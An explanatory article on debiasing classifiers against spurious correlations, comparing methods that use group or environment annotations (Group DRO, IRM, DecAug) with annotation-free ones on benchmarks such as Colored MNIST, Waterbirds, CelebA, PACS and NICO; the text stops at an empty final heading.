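# Debiasing with and without annotations: what each approach requires and how they compare on spurious-correlation benchmarks

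## Spurious correlations and how benchmarks measure them

Debiasing means training a classifier not to rely on features that predict the label in its training data but fail to predict it in new data. The standard example is a photo classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. Annotation-dependent debiasing methods need a record of each training image's background or of which part of the data collection the image came from. Annotation-free methods train without such a record and try to infer the missing information from a trained model's behaviour. Researchers test both kinds on mostly the same few datasets.

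*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the failure with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most of the cow photos show green pasture and most of the camel photos show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. It then fails on photos of cows at the beach. The paper calls a correlation spurious when we should not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In this example, the landscape is a spurious attribute, and the animal's shape is a core feature, which defines the label and stays predictive when the landscape changes.

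Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, put the same idea into probabilities. They treat an input $x$ as a bundle of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

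The first factor comes from the core features and is assumed to stay the same between training and test. The last factor is how common the class is. A spurious correlation appears in the middle factor, which is far above 1 in the training data, because the attribute often occurs with the label, and equal to 1 at test. A classifier that has learned the training value will be too confident in whichever label the attribute occurred with during training.

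### Colored MNIST worked through

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Out of all possible settings $\theta$ of the model's parameters, it looks for the one with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Minimizing this average loss favors any cue that lowers the loss on most examples, whether the cue is a core feature or a spurious one. The effect is easy to calculate in Colored MNIST, where every probability is set by design.

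Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. Shape therefore agrees with the final label in only 75% of images, which limits a classifier that uses only shape to about 75% accuracy. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the final label in 80% of images in one part of the training data, 90% in the other part, and 10% in the test data. Each of these three sets is an environment, a subset of the data in which the spurious attribute predicts the label with a particular strength. In the version that *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses, each training environment has 25,000 images and the test environment has 10,000.

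ERM pools the two training environments, where colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time overall. Label flips and colour flips are independent, so the share of examples with both is the product of their separate shares.

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of pooled training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| no | yes | 21.25% | 2.5% |
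| yes | no | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| no | no | 3.75% | 22.5% |

The two cues point to different labels in the middle two rows, which make up 32.5% of the training images. Colour gives the correct label in about 65% of those cases, so the best rule for the pooled data is to always follow colour, which scores 85%. The same rule scores 10% at test, where random guessing would score 50% and following shape would still score 75%.

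*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact ERM predictor for a simplified task in which shape and colour are each a single bit, coded as plus or minus 1. The predictor's output always has the sign of the colour, and its size is 0.89 when the cues agree and 0.31 when they conflict, so shape affects its confidence but never its decision. When the colour correlation is reversed, its squared-error loss is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero and 0.375 for one that uses only the shape.

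Trained networks come close to these figures. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments, ERM reached 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% at test, while a network given only grey digits reached 73.0% at test. Both ERM scores are slightly above what following colour alone would give. To score over 85% in training, the network must also have fitted the noise in some individual images. At test, colour is wrong nine times in ten, so almost any departure from the colour rule raises accuracy.

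An ERM predictor's decisions follow whichever cue is stronger in the pooled data, whether or not that cue is spurious. In Colored MNIST the stronger cue is colour, because the 25% label noise makes shape less predictive. Kamath and colleagues also work out a case in which shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour 20% or 25%. There the decisions follow shape, so they stay 90% correct when the colour correlation reverses, although the loss still rises from about 0.15 to 0.28.

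Pooling the two training environments also discards the record of which image came from which environment. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape does so 75% of the time in both. With the environments labelled, this difference shows that colour is the unstable cue. Invariant learning, which trains a model whose features predict the label equally well in every environment, depends on this difference.

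### Groups and worst-group accuracy

ERM relies on spurious features even in photographs, which rarely have a quarter of their labels wrong, and even though a bird's shape could in principle identify it almost perfectly. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that spurious features are often easier to detect than the real ones, and that large networks learn the easier solution.

The best-known test is Waterbirds, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced. Its images were made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. These examples are called bias-aligned because the attribute, here the background, agrees with the label, and the rest are called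 bias-conflicting.

A group is the set of examples that share the same label and spurious attribute value, so Waterbirds has four groups. The largest, landbirds on land, holds 3,498 of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, holds 56. The 95% rule implies that there are roughly 180 landbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would therefore misclassify about 240 training images, or 5%, including all 56 waterbirds on land.

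Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM training early, the model scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, which is nearly what the background rule would give. When they trained it until it fitted the data completely, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. This second model made no errors on any training group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the failure. It most likely memorised those 56 examples without learning anything about waterbirds that carries over to new pictures.

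Groups and environments divide the data differently. In Colored MNIST, each group contains one combination of label and colour, while both training environments contain all four, in different proportions.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has a naturally occurring spurious correlation. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 71,629 belong to the largest group and 1,387 to the smallest, blond men. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, ERM scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The worst-group score is lower than on Waterbirds even though CelebA's smallest group has about 25 times as many images, so a large absolute number of rare examples does not guarantee good worst-group performance. The smallest group makes up a similar share of both datasets, 0.9% of CelebA and 1.2% of Waterbirds.

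CivilComments tests for the same problem in text. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for data that change between training and use, has 450,000 comments on online articles, 269,038 of them for training. The task is to detect toxic comments, but a classifier may treat any mention of, say, Muslims or gay people as a sign of toxicity. Crowdworkers marked which of eight demographic identities each comment mentions. Pairing each identity with each label, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Comments that mention none of the eight belong to no group.

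On CivilComments, an ERM model in *WILDS* scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst group. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often during training, without using the identity annotations, raised the worst-group score to 69.2%, so much of the original gap must have come from the rarity of toxic comments. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues classify the dataset under class and attribute imbalance rather than spurious correlation. A gain on CivilComments is therefore weaker evidence that a method has removed a shortcut than a gain on Waterbirds would be. Scores from different papers may also not be comparable, since Yang and colleagues list only 148,304 training comments.

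All these datasets rely on one kind of attribute named in advance, but Biased MNIST, which contains several biases at once, and GQA-OOD, a test of answering questions about images, do not.

### Unseen styles and contexts

Other benchmarks leave some domains out of the training data. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS because existing tests of this kind contained only photographs, which ordinary deep networks already handled well. PACS has 9,991 images of seven categories, such as dog, guitar and house, in four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Researchers train on three domains and test on the fourth. A network may therefore fail on sketches because it has never seen one, even if it did not use drawing style as a stand-in for the label.

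He, Shen and Cui (2019), in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, built NICO by typing pairs of class and context into image search engines. It has nearly 25,000 images of 19 kinds of animal and vehicle. Its 188 contexts include backgrounds, as in "cat on snow", and properties of the object, as in "climbing monkey". An experimenter can make one context dominate a class in training, hold some contexts back for the test, or do both. When He, Shen and Cui split the images at random instead, their network, trained from scratch, got only 49.6% accuracy on animals and 63.0% on vehicles, so a low score on NICO does not by itself indicate that a model relies on a shortcut.

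*DecAug* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which introduces one of the annotation-dependent methods, names two problems. Correlation shift is a change in how strongly an attribute correlates with the label, as in Colored MNIST. Diversity shift is the appearance of new kinds of surroundings, as in PACS. NICO has both, and in the paper's experiments the test contexts never occur in training. DecAug trains on what the paper calls context labels, which name an attribute in NICO but only identify the domain or environment in PACS and Colored MNIST.

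### Where the labels enter

Such annotations can be needed at three stages. During training, a method may need the group or environment of every example. During validation, choosing hyperparameters and a stopping point (model selection) by worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the validation set, even if training used none. At test time, computing worst-group accuracy requires the group of each test example. Colored MNIST, PACS and NICO don't need group labels at test time because their test sets as a whole differ from the training data, so any loss of performance shows up in plain accuracy.

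"Annotation-free" describes only the training stage, so a method with that label may still use annotations later. Yang and colleagues run their comparison three times, with attributes known in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. They regard the last setting as the most realistic. Waterbirds is a more favorable case because in its validation set, unlike its training set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Sagawa and colleagues caution that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

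The background labels in Waterbirds required no separate annotation because the dataset's makers chose the background of each image. For other datasets, such labels can be expensive or impossible to obtain. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that privacy rules may forbid collecting them. Even when there are plenty of records, such as which hospital or device produced a medical image, it may be unclear which ones to use to divide the data.

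Methods that work without annotations use a reference model, which is trained first, usually by ERM, and whose errors or outputs are then used to sort the training data for a second model. On Colored MNIST, a reference model that followed colour exactly would misclassify 5,000 images in the first training environment and 2,500 in the second. Those 7,500 are exactly the bias-conflicting images, so the model's errors would identify them without an annotator. This requires a reference model that is biased in the right way, however. The fully trained Waterbirds model made no errors on its training set, so its errors could not have been used to sort the data. Each method that drops the labels therefore needs something else in their place, and a comparison should identify what that is.

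## The case for labels: training on annotated groups and environments

The main argument for annotation is that training data alone may not reveal which feature is spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *ZIN* with Colored MNIST, where the label comes from the digit's shape, and colour is the unstable cue. The pooled data would be exactly the same if colour determined the label with 15% noise in both environments, and shape agreed with the label 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Colour would then be the core feature and shape the spurious attribute. An algorithm that receives only images and labels cannot tell the two cases apart, so whatever it learns will fail in at least one of them. Environment labels distinguish them, because in each case only one feature is equally accurate in both environments.

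Lin and colleagues built the reversed dataset and trained several methods on it and on Colored MNIST. IRM, which uses environment labels, reached 66.4% on the Colored MNIST test set and 84.7% on the reversed one. EIIL, which infers environments from a reference model, reached 67.2% and 17.8%. The paper also proves that for any pooled distribution of this kind, some other process with different core features generates the same data, so annotation-free methods can't be guaranteed to work, though they may still succeed in practice. EIIL matched IRM on ordinary Colored MNIST because it assumes that the reference model relies on the spurious feature, as it did there.

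Pooling environments can make a spurious feature look as reliable as the core one. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives an example in which the core feature is wrong 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious one is wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. After pooling, both are wrong 20% of the time.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that researchers often discard information about where their data came from. The original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier and removes evidence of which patterns hold across writers.

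### Group reweighting

Group labels are more specific than environment labels, since they record the spurious attribute itself. The simplest way to use them is to make rare groups count for more in the average loss. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, give the usual weight for an example in group $g$:

$$c_g = \frac{1}{m\,\pi_g} = \frac{n}{m\,n_g}$$

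Here $m$ is the number of groups, $\pi_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data, $n_g$ is its size and $n$ is the size of the training set. Each example's loss therefore has a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups. Weighting each image inversely to its group's size gives every group a quarter of the total weight. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 56), or about 21.4, while each of the 3,498 landbirds on land gets about 0.34. A classifier that looks only at the background gets two of the four groups entirely wrong, so its error rises from 5% on the unweighted data to 50% on the weighted data.

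Downsampling achieves the same balance by discarding images until every group is the size of the smallest. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same solution with unlimited data. With real data they differ, since downsampling Waterbirds would leave only 224 images.

### Group DRO

Fixed weights take no account of how hard each group is to learn. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to the losses. Sagawa and colleagues define its objective as the lowest possible loss on whichever group has the highest:

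$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A model trained for the worst case over every distribution close to the training data may lose accuracy because some of those distributions are implausible. To avoid this, researchers can use prior knowledge of the spurious correlation to define groups, then train for the worst case over different mixtures of those groups.

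Computing every group's full loss at each step would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group, with all the weights summing to 1. In its basic form, one step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
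4. Update the model's parameters by gradient descent, with the step scaled by $q_g$.

Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25, the step size is 0.1 and the drawn example has a loss of 2. The weight of that example's group rises to 0.25 × $e^{0.2}$, or 0.305. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then brings it to 0.289 and lowers the other three to 0.237. A group that keeps producing high losses gains weight until the model fits it better. An earlier version of the algorithm picked the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

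When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some set of fixed group weights would give the same answer as Group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the Group DRO problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such weights may not exist. On MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, reweighting by group size lowered worst-group accuracy slightly below ERM's, while Group DRO raised it by about 11 points.

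Group DRO also has a weakness that more labels cannot fix. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, and once the loss is near zero in every group, Group DRO has little left to improve. Trained this way, it scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, the same as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the data completely, either by stopping early or by penalizing large parameters much more heavily than usual. On CelebA they raised the penalty coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.1, and worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%. With the same penalty, ERM scored only 37.8%. When a network cannot fit every example, accuracy under ERM falls most on the smallest group, because errors there add least to the average loss.

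Small groups can still overfit under this penalty. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $C$ is a tuning constant. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

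A network can improve its worst-group accuracy while still encoding the spurious attribute. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) estimates how much information a network's features carry about gender beyond what hair colour explains. On CelebA, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 77.6% but lowered this measure only from 0.435 to 0.409. Adding a penalty on the measure itself, which also requires gender labels, lowered it to 0.045 and raised worst-group accuracy to 85.4%. Most of Group DRO's gain in this experiment therefore seems to have come from changing how the network uses its features, which fits the finding that retraining only the last layer can also raise worst-group accuracy substantially.

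### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires only environment labels, so nobody has to identify the spurious attribute in advance. Group DRO, given the same labels, can still rely on that attribute. In Colored MNIST, predicting from colour is 80% accurate in the worse of the two training environments, and predicting from shape is 75% accurate in both, so a method that minimizes the worst environment's loss still favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such training amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses. It prepares a model for mixtures of the training environments, but not for an environment where the correlation reverses.

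IRM instead looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment at once. For the usual loss functions, this means that the expected label for a given representation must be the same in every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{e} \mid \Phi(X^{e}) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

In Colored MNIST, shape satisfies this condition but colour does not. Among the representations that satisfy the condition, IRM picks the one with the lowest total loss, which excludes useless solutions such as ignoring the image.

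Enforcing the condition exactly would require finding the best classifier in every environment each time the representation changes. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces this with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\Phi$ is now the whole network, including its output. $w$ is a dummy multiplier on the outputs, fixed at 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ shows whether scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the classifier is not optimal there, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly this is penalized.

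The penalty is easy to calculate in the simplified Colored MNIST of Kamath and colleagues, where labels and cues are plus or minus 1 and the loss is half the squared error. On the pooled data, the best colour-only predictor outputs 0.7 times the colour. The best multiple is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so the gradients are 0.07 and −0.07 and the squared penalties add up to 0.0098. The best multiple of the shape is 0.5 in both environments, so the shape predictor has no penalty, but its total loss is higher, at 0.75 against 0.51. The IRMv1 objective is lower for the shape predictor than for this colour predictor only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 25, so the result depends on tuning as well as on the environment labels.

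IRM also depends on how the environments were formed. Arjovsky and colleagues require environments that differ but share the same relationship between the core features and the label. A random split fails the first requirement because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can create differences, but it may also introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the shared relationship. An environment label is therefore useful only if it reflects a real difference in how the data arose, such as the location or the measurement conditions.

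### Few environments and non-linear data

Two environments are enough for IRM in Colored MNIST, where colour is the only spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse data in which the core and spurious features follow normal distributions and the input is a linear mixture of them. They show that IRM finds the ideal classifier for such data only if there are more environments than spurious features, so 100 spurious features would require at least 101 environments. With fewer, some combination of the spurious features predicts the label equally well in every training environment. This combination satisfies IRM's invariance requirement and lowers the loss, so the optimal solution uses it.

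Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a guarantee for IRM on non-linear data, and Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear case where it fails. They describe a predictor that behaves like the ideal invariant classifier on nearly all the training data and like ERM everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows, so with many such features the objective barely penalizes it. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it makes nearly the same predictions as ERM, and if the correlations reverse there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. The proof shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training a network will find it.

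The IRMv1 penalty can also miss a spurious feature in a very simple problem. In one example from Kamath and colleagues, shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour is wrong 20% or 25% of the time, depending on the environment. The lowest-loss predictor with zero penalty outputs 0.96 when the cues agree and 0.29 when they conflict, always with the sign of the shape. Its outputs depend on colour, but the penalty is still zero because rescaling them would not reduce the loss in either environment. When the colour correlation reverses, the predictor's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for a predictor that satisfies the full invariance condition. As with ERM in this example, the reversal harms the predictor's confidence but not its accuracy.

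On photographs, the environments may differ too little for IRM to help. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, divided Waterbirds into two environments, with a third of each minority group in one and two thirds in the other. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 78.5%, below ERM's 81.5%. On a similar division of CelebA, IRM scored about 4 points higher than ERM, but its results varied by about as much between runs. They note that the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than 2 points between these environments, compared with 10 points in Colored MNIST.

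### Noisy, incomplete and wrong annotations

All these methods assume the annotations are correct, but annotators make mistakes. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that up to 40% of the class labels people give to images can be wrong, and they expect annotations of the spurious attribute to be about as noisy.

Their formulas show why a small error rate matters. Suppose two classes are equally common and 5% of each appears on the unusual background, so each minority group holds 2.5% of the data and each majority group holds 47.5%. If annotators record the wrong background for a random 5% of images, each labelled minority group contains 95% of the true minority group (2.375% of the data) and 5% of the majority group from the same class (also 2.375%). Half of the examples labelled as minority are therefore majority examples. Reweighting by these labels gives each true minority group about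 12.6% of the total weight instead of 25%, and a classifier that uses only the background is correct on about 75% of the weighted data instead of 50%. With 10% errors, it is correct on about 84%.

Stromberg and colleagues prove that the worst-group accuracy of both reweighting and downsampling declines steadily with this kind of noise and falls to ERM's level when half the annotations are wrong. The proof assumes a linear classifier, unlimited data and symmetrical groups. They report the same trend on real datasets, where their annotation-free method outperformed the leading methods that use annotations at only 5% noise. Their method trains a heavily restricted linear model and treats its mistakes as a sign that an example belongs to a minority group. When the annotations were perfect, it did only slightly worse than the methods that used them.

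A small set of reliable group labels can also help when class labels are wrong. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a carefully annotated subset to weight each remaining training example. The method's worst-group accuracy barely fell when up to 40% of the class labels outside that subset were wrong, because it gave almost no weight to most of the mislabelled minority examples.

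There is less evidence on what happens when the annotations describe the wrong attribute. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four attributes that were not the source of the problem, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, so the experiment does not test an attribute unrelated to the shortcut. Reweighting Waterbirds by an unrelated attribute, such as photo brightness, would balance bright and dark images within each class but leave 95% of waterbirds on water.

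Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, replaces environment labels with any extra variable recorded alongside the data, such as the date or location of a satellite image. It learns to divide the data by that variable into the environments where the current features look least stable, while training the features to be stable across them. The paper proves that this finds the core features under certain conditions, and in its experiments ZIN performed about as well as IRM with the true environments. Getting around the impossibility result therefore takes some information beyond the inputs and labels, or an assumption that substitutes for it, but not full annotation of the spurious attribute.

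### Choosing what to suppress

Some recent methods still require environment labels, on the grounds that these often exist already. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (Makino, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses medical and biological images pooled from several hospitals or laboratory wells (the small chambers that hold cell samples). Researchers can correct known differences between these sources by hand, for example by altering colours to remove variation in tissue stains, but they must then check that they haven't removed anything useful, and they can't correct differences they don't know about. A label recording the hospital or well covers both known and unknown differences.

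SCIL trains one representation to group images by class and a second to group them by environment, much as DecAug does. An additional penalty, with strength $\alpha$, discourages the first representation from placing images from the same environment closer together. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset from five hospitals, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 192 increased accuracy in an unseen hospital from 61.9% to 72.7%. But Makino and colleagues chose 192 after looking at the test results. Choosing by accuracy on data from the training hospitals would have selected 0, which switches the penalty off, so environment labels alone are not enough to determine how strongly to enforce invariance.

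SCIL did not improve accuracy on PACS or on VLCS, a similar benchmark. On both, models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data, and Makino and colleagues expect the method to help only when a shortcut makes those two goals conflict. They also require users to justify suppressing whatever the environment label captures. Hospitals can differ in their patients and disease rates as well as their stains, so removing all traces of the hospital may remove medically useful information or harm particular groups of patients.

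## DecAug: augmenting features with the help of context labels

DecAug, the method of Bai and colleagues, uses context labels but keeps a set of context-related features instead of trying to erase them. It alters these features during training so that they predict the class less reliably. The name combines the method's two steps, decomposition and augmentation (training on altered copies of the data). The survey *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) classifies DecAug as gradient-based augmentation because it alters features inside the network and does not generate new images.

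DecAug is meant to handle both correlation shift and diversity shift, which *OoD-Bench* (2021) later defined formally. Under its definitions, diversity shift comes from contexts that occur in only one of two datasets, and correlation shift comes from contexts that occur in both but with different probabilities.

### Two branches on a shared backbone

Each training example consists of an image $x$, a class label $y$ and a context label $c$. A shared network, the backbone $g$, turns the image into features $z = g(x)$, and two smaller networks process these features separately. The category branch computes $z^1 = f_1(z)$, from which a classifier $h_1$ predicts the class. The context branch computes $z^2 = f_2(z)$, from which a classifier $h_2$ predicts the context. Both branches use the standard classification loss, cross-entropy:

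$$\mathcal{L}^1 = \ell(h_1(z^1), y), \qquad \mathcal{L}^2 = \ell(h_2(z^2), c)$$

These two losses alone do not keep the branches apart. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, the category branch can still lower its loss by responding to grass. DecAug therefore compares the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared features, $G^1 = \nabla_z \mathcal{L}^1$ and $G^2 = \nabla_z \mathcal{L}^2$. Each gradient points in the direction in which a small change to $z$ would raise that loss fastest. The orthogonality loss is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

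$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{orth}} = \left( \frac{G^1}{\|G^1\|} \cdot \frac{G^2}{\|G^2\|} \right)^2$$

It is 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. When the gradients are at right angles, a small change that most disturbs the context prediction barely affects the class prediction.

Suppose $z$ has only two components, shape and background, and the context loss depends only on the background, so that $G^2 = (0, 1)$. If $G^1 = (3, 4)$, the class prediction depends on both components, the cosine is 4/5, and the orthogonality loss is 0.64. If training weakens the dependence on background until $G^1 = (3, 1)$, the loss falls to 0.1. It reaches zero when $G^1 = (3, 0)$, where the class prediction no longer responds to the background.

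Bai (2022), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a master's thesis that appeared online in 2024, proves a result for a similar case. The label $y$ equals a core feature $x_1$ plus noise, a second feature $x_2$ equals $y$ plus noise, and the context $c$ equals $x_2$ plus noise. One linear predictor estimates the label as $a x_1 + b x_2$, and another estimates the context. The context loss is lowest when the context predictor uses $x_2$ alone, and the orthogonality loss is then

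$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{orth}} = \frac{b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

This is zero only if $b = 0$, so the context and orthogonality losses both reach their minimum only when the label predictor ignores $x_2$.

The theorem leaves out the category loss, which favors using the spurious feature $x_2$, so it does not show that training on the full loss removes that feature. If $x_1$ and all the noise terms have a variance of 1, the label predictor with the lowest squared error gives both features a weight of 0.5. Its error is 0.5, and ignoring $x_2$ would double it. Adding the orthogonality loss with a coefficient of 0.01, the best value in the PACS experiments, would lower the weight on $x_2$ only to about 0.495. The orthogonality loss may do more in a deep network trained on clean photographs, where shape alone can fit nearly all the labels and ignoring the context would barely raise the category loss.

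### The adversarial step and the full loss

DecAug next perturbs the context features. It computes the gradient of the context loss with respect to $z^2$, written $G^{\text{aug}}$, and takes a step in that direction:

$$\tilde{z}^2 = z^2 + \alpha \, \epsilon \, \frac{G^{\text{aug}}}{\|G^{\text{aug}}\|}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the maximum step length and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a gradient of $(3, 4)$, context features of $(2, 1)$ become $(2.3, 1.4)$. The step is adversarial because, unlike random noise, it goes in the direction that makes the true context hardest to recognise.

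A final classifier $h$ receives the category features and the perturbed context features joined into one vector, and has to predict the original class. A cow on grass is still labelled a cow after its context features have moved away from those typical of grass. The loss for each example adds up all the parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(h([z^1, \tilde{z}^2]), y) + \lambda^1 \mathcal{L}^1 + \lambda^2 \mathcal{L}^2 + \lambda^{\text{orth}} \mathcal{L}^{\text{orth}}$$

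The three coefficients $\lambda$ set the weight of each part, and gradient descent trains the backbone, both branches and all three classifiers together. The coefficients and the step length $\epsilon$ add four settings to tune beyond those of ordinary training.

The orthogonality loss constrains the classifiers of the two branches but not the final classifier, which receives the context features directly. Only the perturbation discourages the final classifier from using those features as a shortcut. Computing the perturbation requires the context label, which test images lack, so the final classifier presumably receives unperturbed features at test time.

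### What the context label records

In PACS, the context label is the image's domain, such as photo or cartoon. This suits the method because drawing style is easy to see and is what changes at test time.

In Colored MNIST, the context label is only the environment number, which is almost impossible to infer from an image. Red and green digits are about equally common in both training environments, so colour alone does not help. Colour and shape indicate the same label in 65% of images in one environment and 70% in the other, so the best guess based on both cues identifies the environment only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The context branch therefore has very little to learn from, and its task does not lead it to isolate colour.

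The context labels in NICO's training data are attributes, which include backgrounds such as "on snow" but also "flying", "brown", "double decker" and "sailboat". A sailboat is always a boat, so features that reveal this context also reveal the class, and pushing the two gradients apart could remove useful information. Wei, Yuan and Chen (2022) object in *EiHi Net* that context labels add work and that many contexts are hard to categorize. Their method trains on class labels alone.

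### Results on three datasets

Bai and colleagues compared DecAug with methods from several lines of research. Risk extrapolation (REx) trains a model to minimize the worst linear combination of the environments' losses. CuMix blends images from different domains. JiGen, which does not need context labels, trains a network both to classify images and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from them. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with the best competing method in each row.

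| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Best competitor | DecAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 17.1 | 66.9 | 68.7 (REx) | 69.6 |
| PACS, average of four domains | 79.05 | 75.92 | 81.60 (CuMix) | 82.39 |
| NICO, animals | 75.87 | 59.17 | 84.95 (JiGen) | 85.23 |
| NICO, vehicles | 74.52 | 62.00 | 79.45 (JiGen) | 80.12 |

DecAug has the highest score in every row, while the other methods do well on some datasets and badly on others. IRM scores far above ERM on Colored MNIST but below it on PACS and NICO. JiGen nearly matches DecAug on NICO but scores 11.91% on Colored MNIST, close to the 10% that a model would score by following colour.

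The Colored MNIST experiment added DecAug to IRMv1, the penalty-based version of IRM, so the score reflects both methods. IRM scored 69.6% with DecAug and 66.9% without it. This gain of 2.7 points is about the size of the variation between runs, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.5. The paper gives no score for DecAug without IRMv1, but IRMv1 probably accounts for most of the improvement over ERM, since the environment number can barely be inferred from the images.

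On PACS, DecAug's gain over ERM depends heavily on which domain is held out. DecAug beats ERM by 7.9 points on sketches, 4.8 on cartoons and 1.2 on art paintings, but is 0.4 points worse on photos. The average gain is 3.3 points, and the largest is on sketches, the domain where ERM is weakest.

The NICO results are the most direct evidence on whether context labels are worth collecting. DecAug beats ERM by 9.4 points on animals and 5.6 on vehicles. JiGen, which doesn't use context labels, achieves nearly all of this gain, trailing DecAug by only 0.3 and 0.7 points. The paper gives no standard deviations for NICO, so these small differences may be due to chance.

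### Which parts of the method matter

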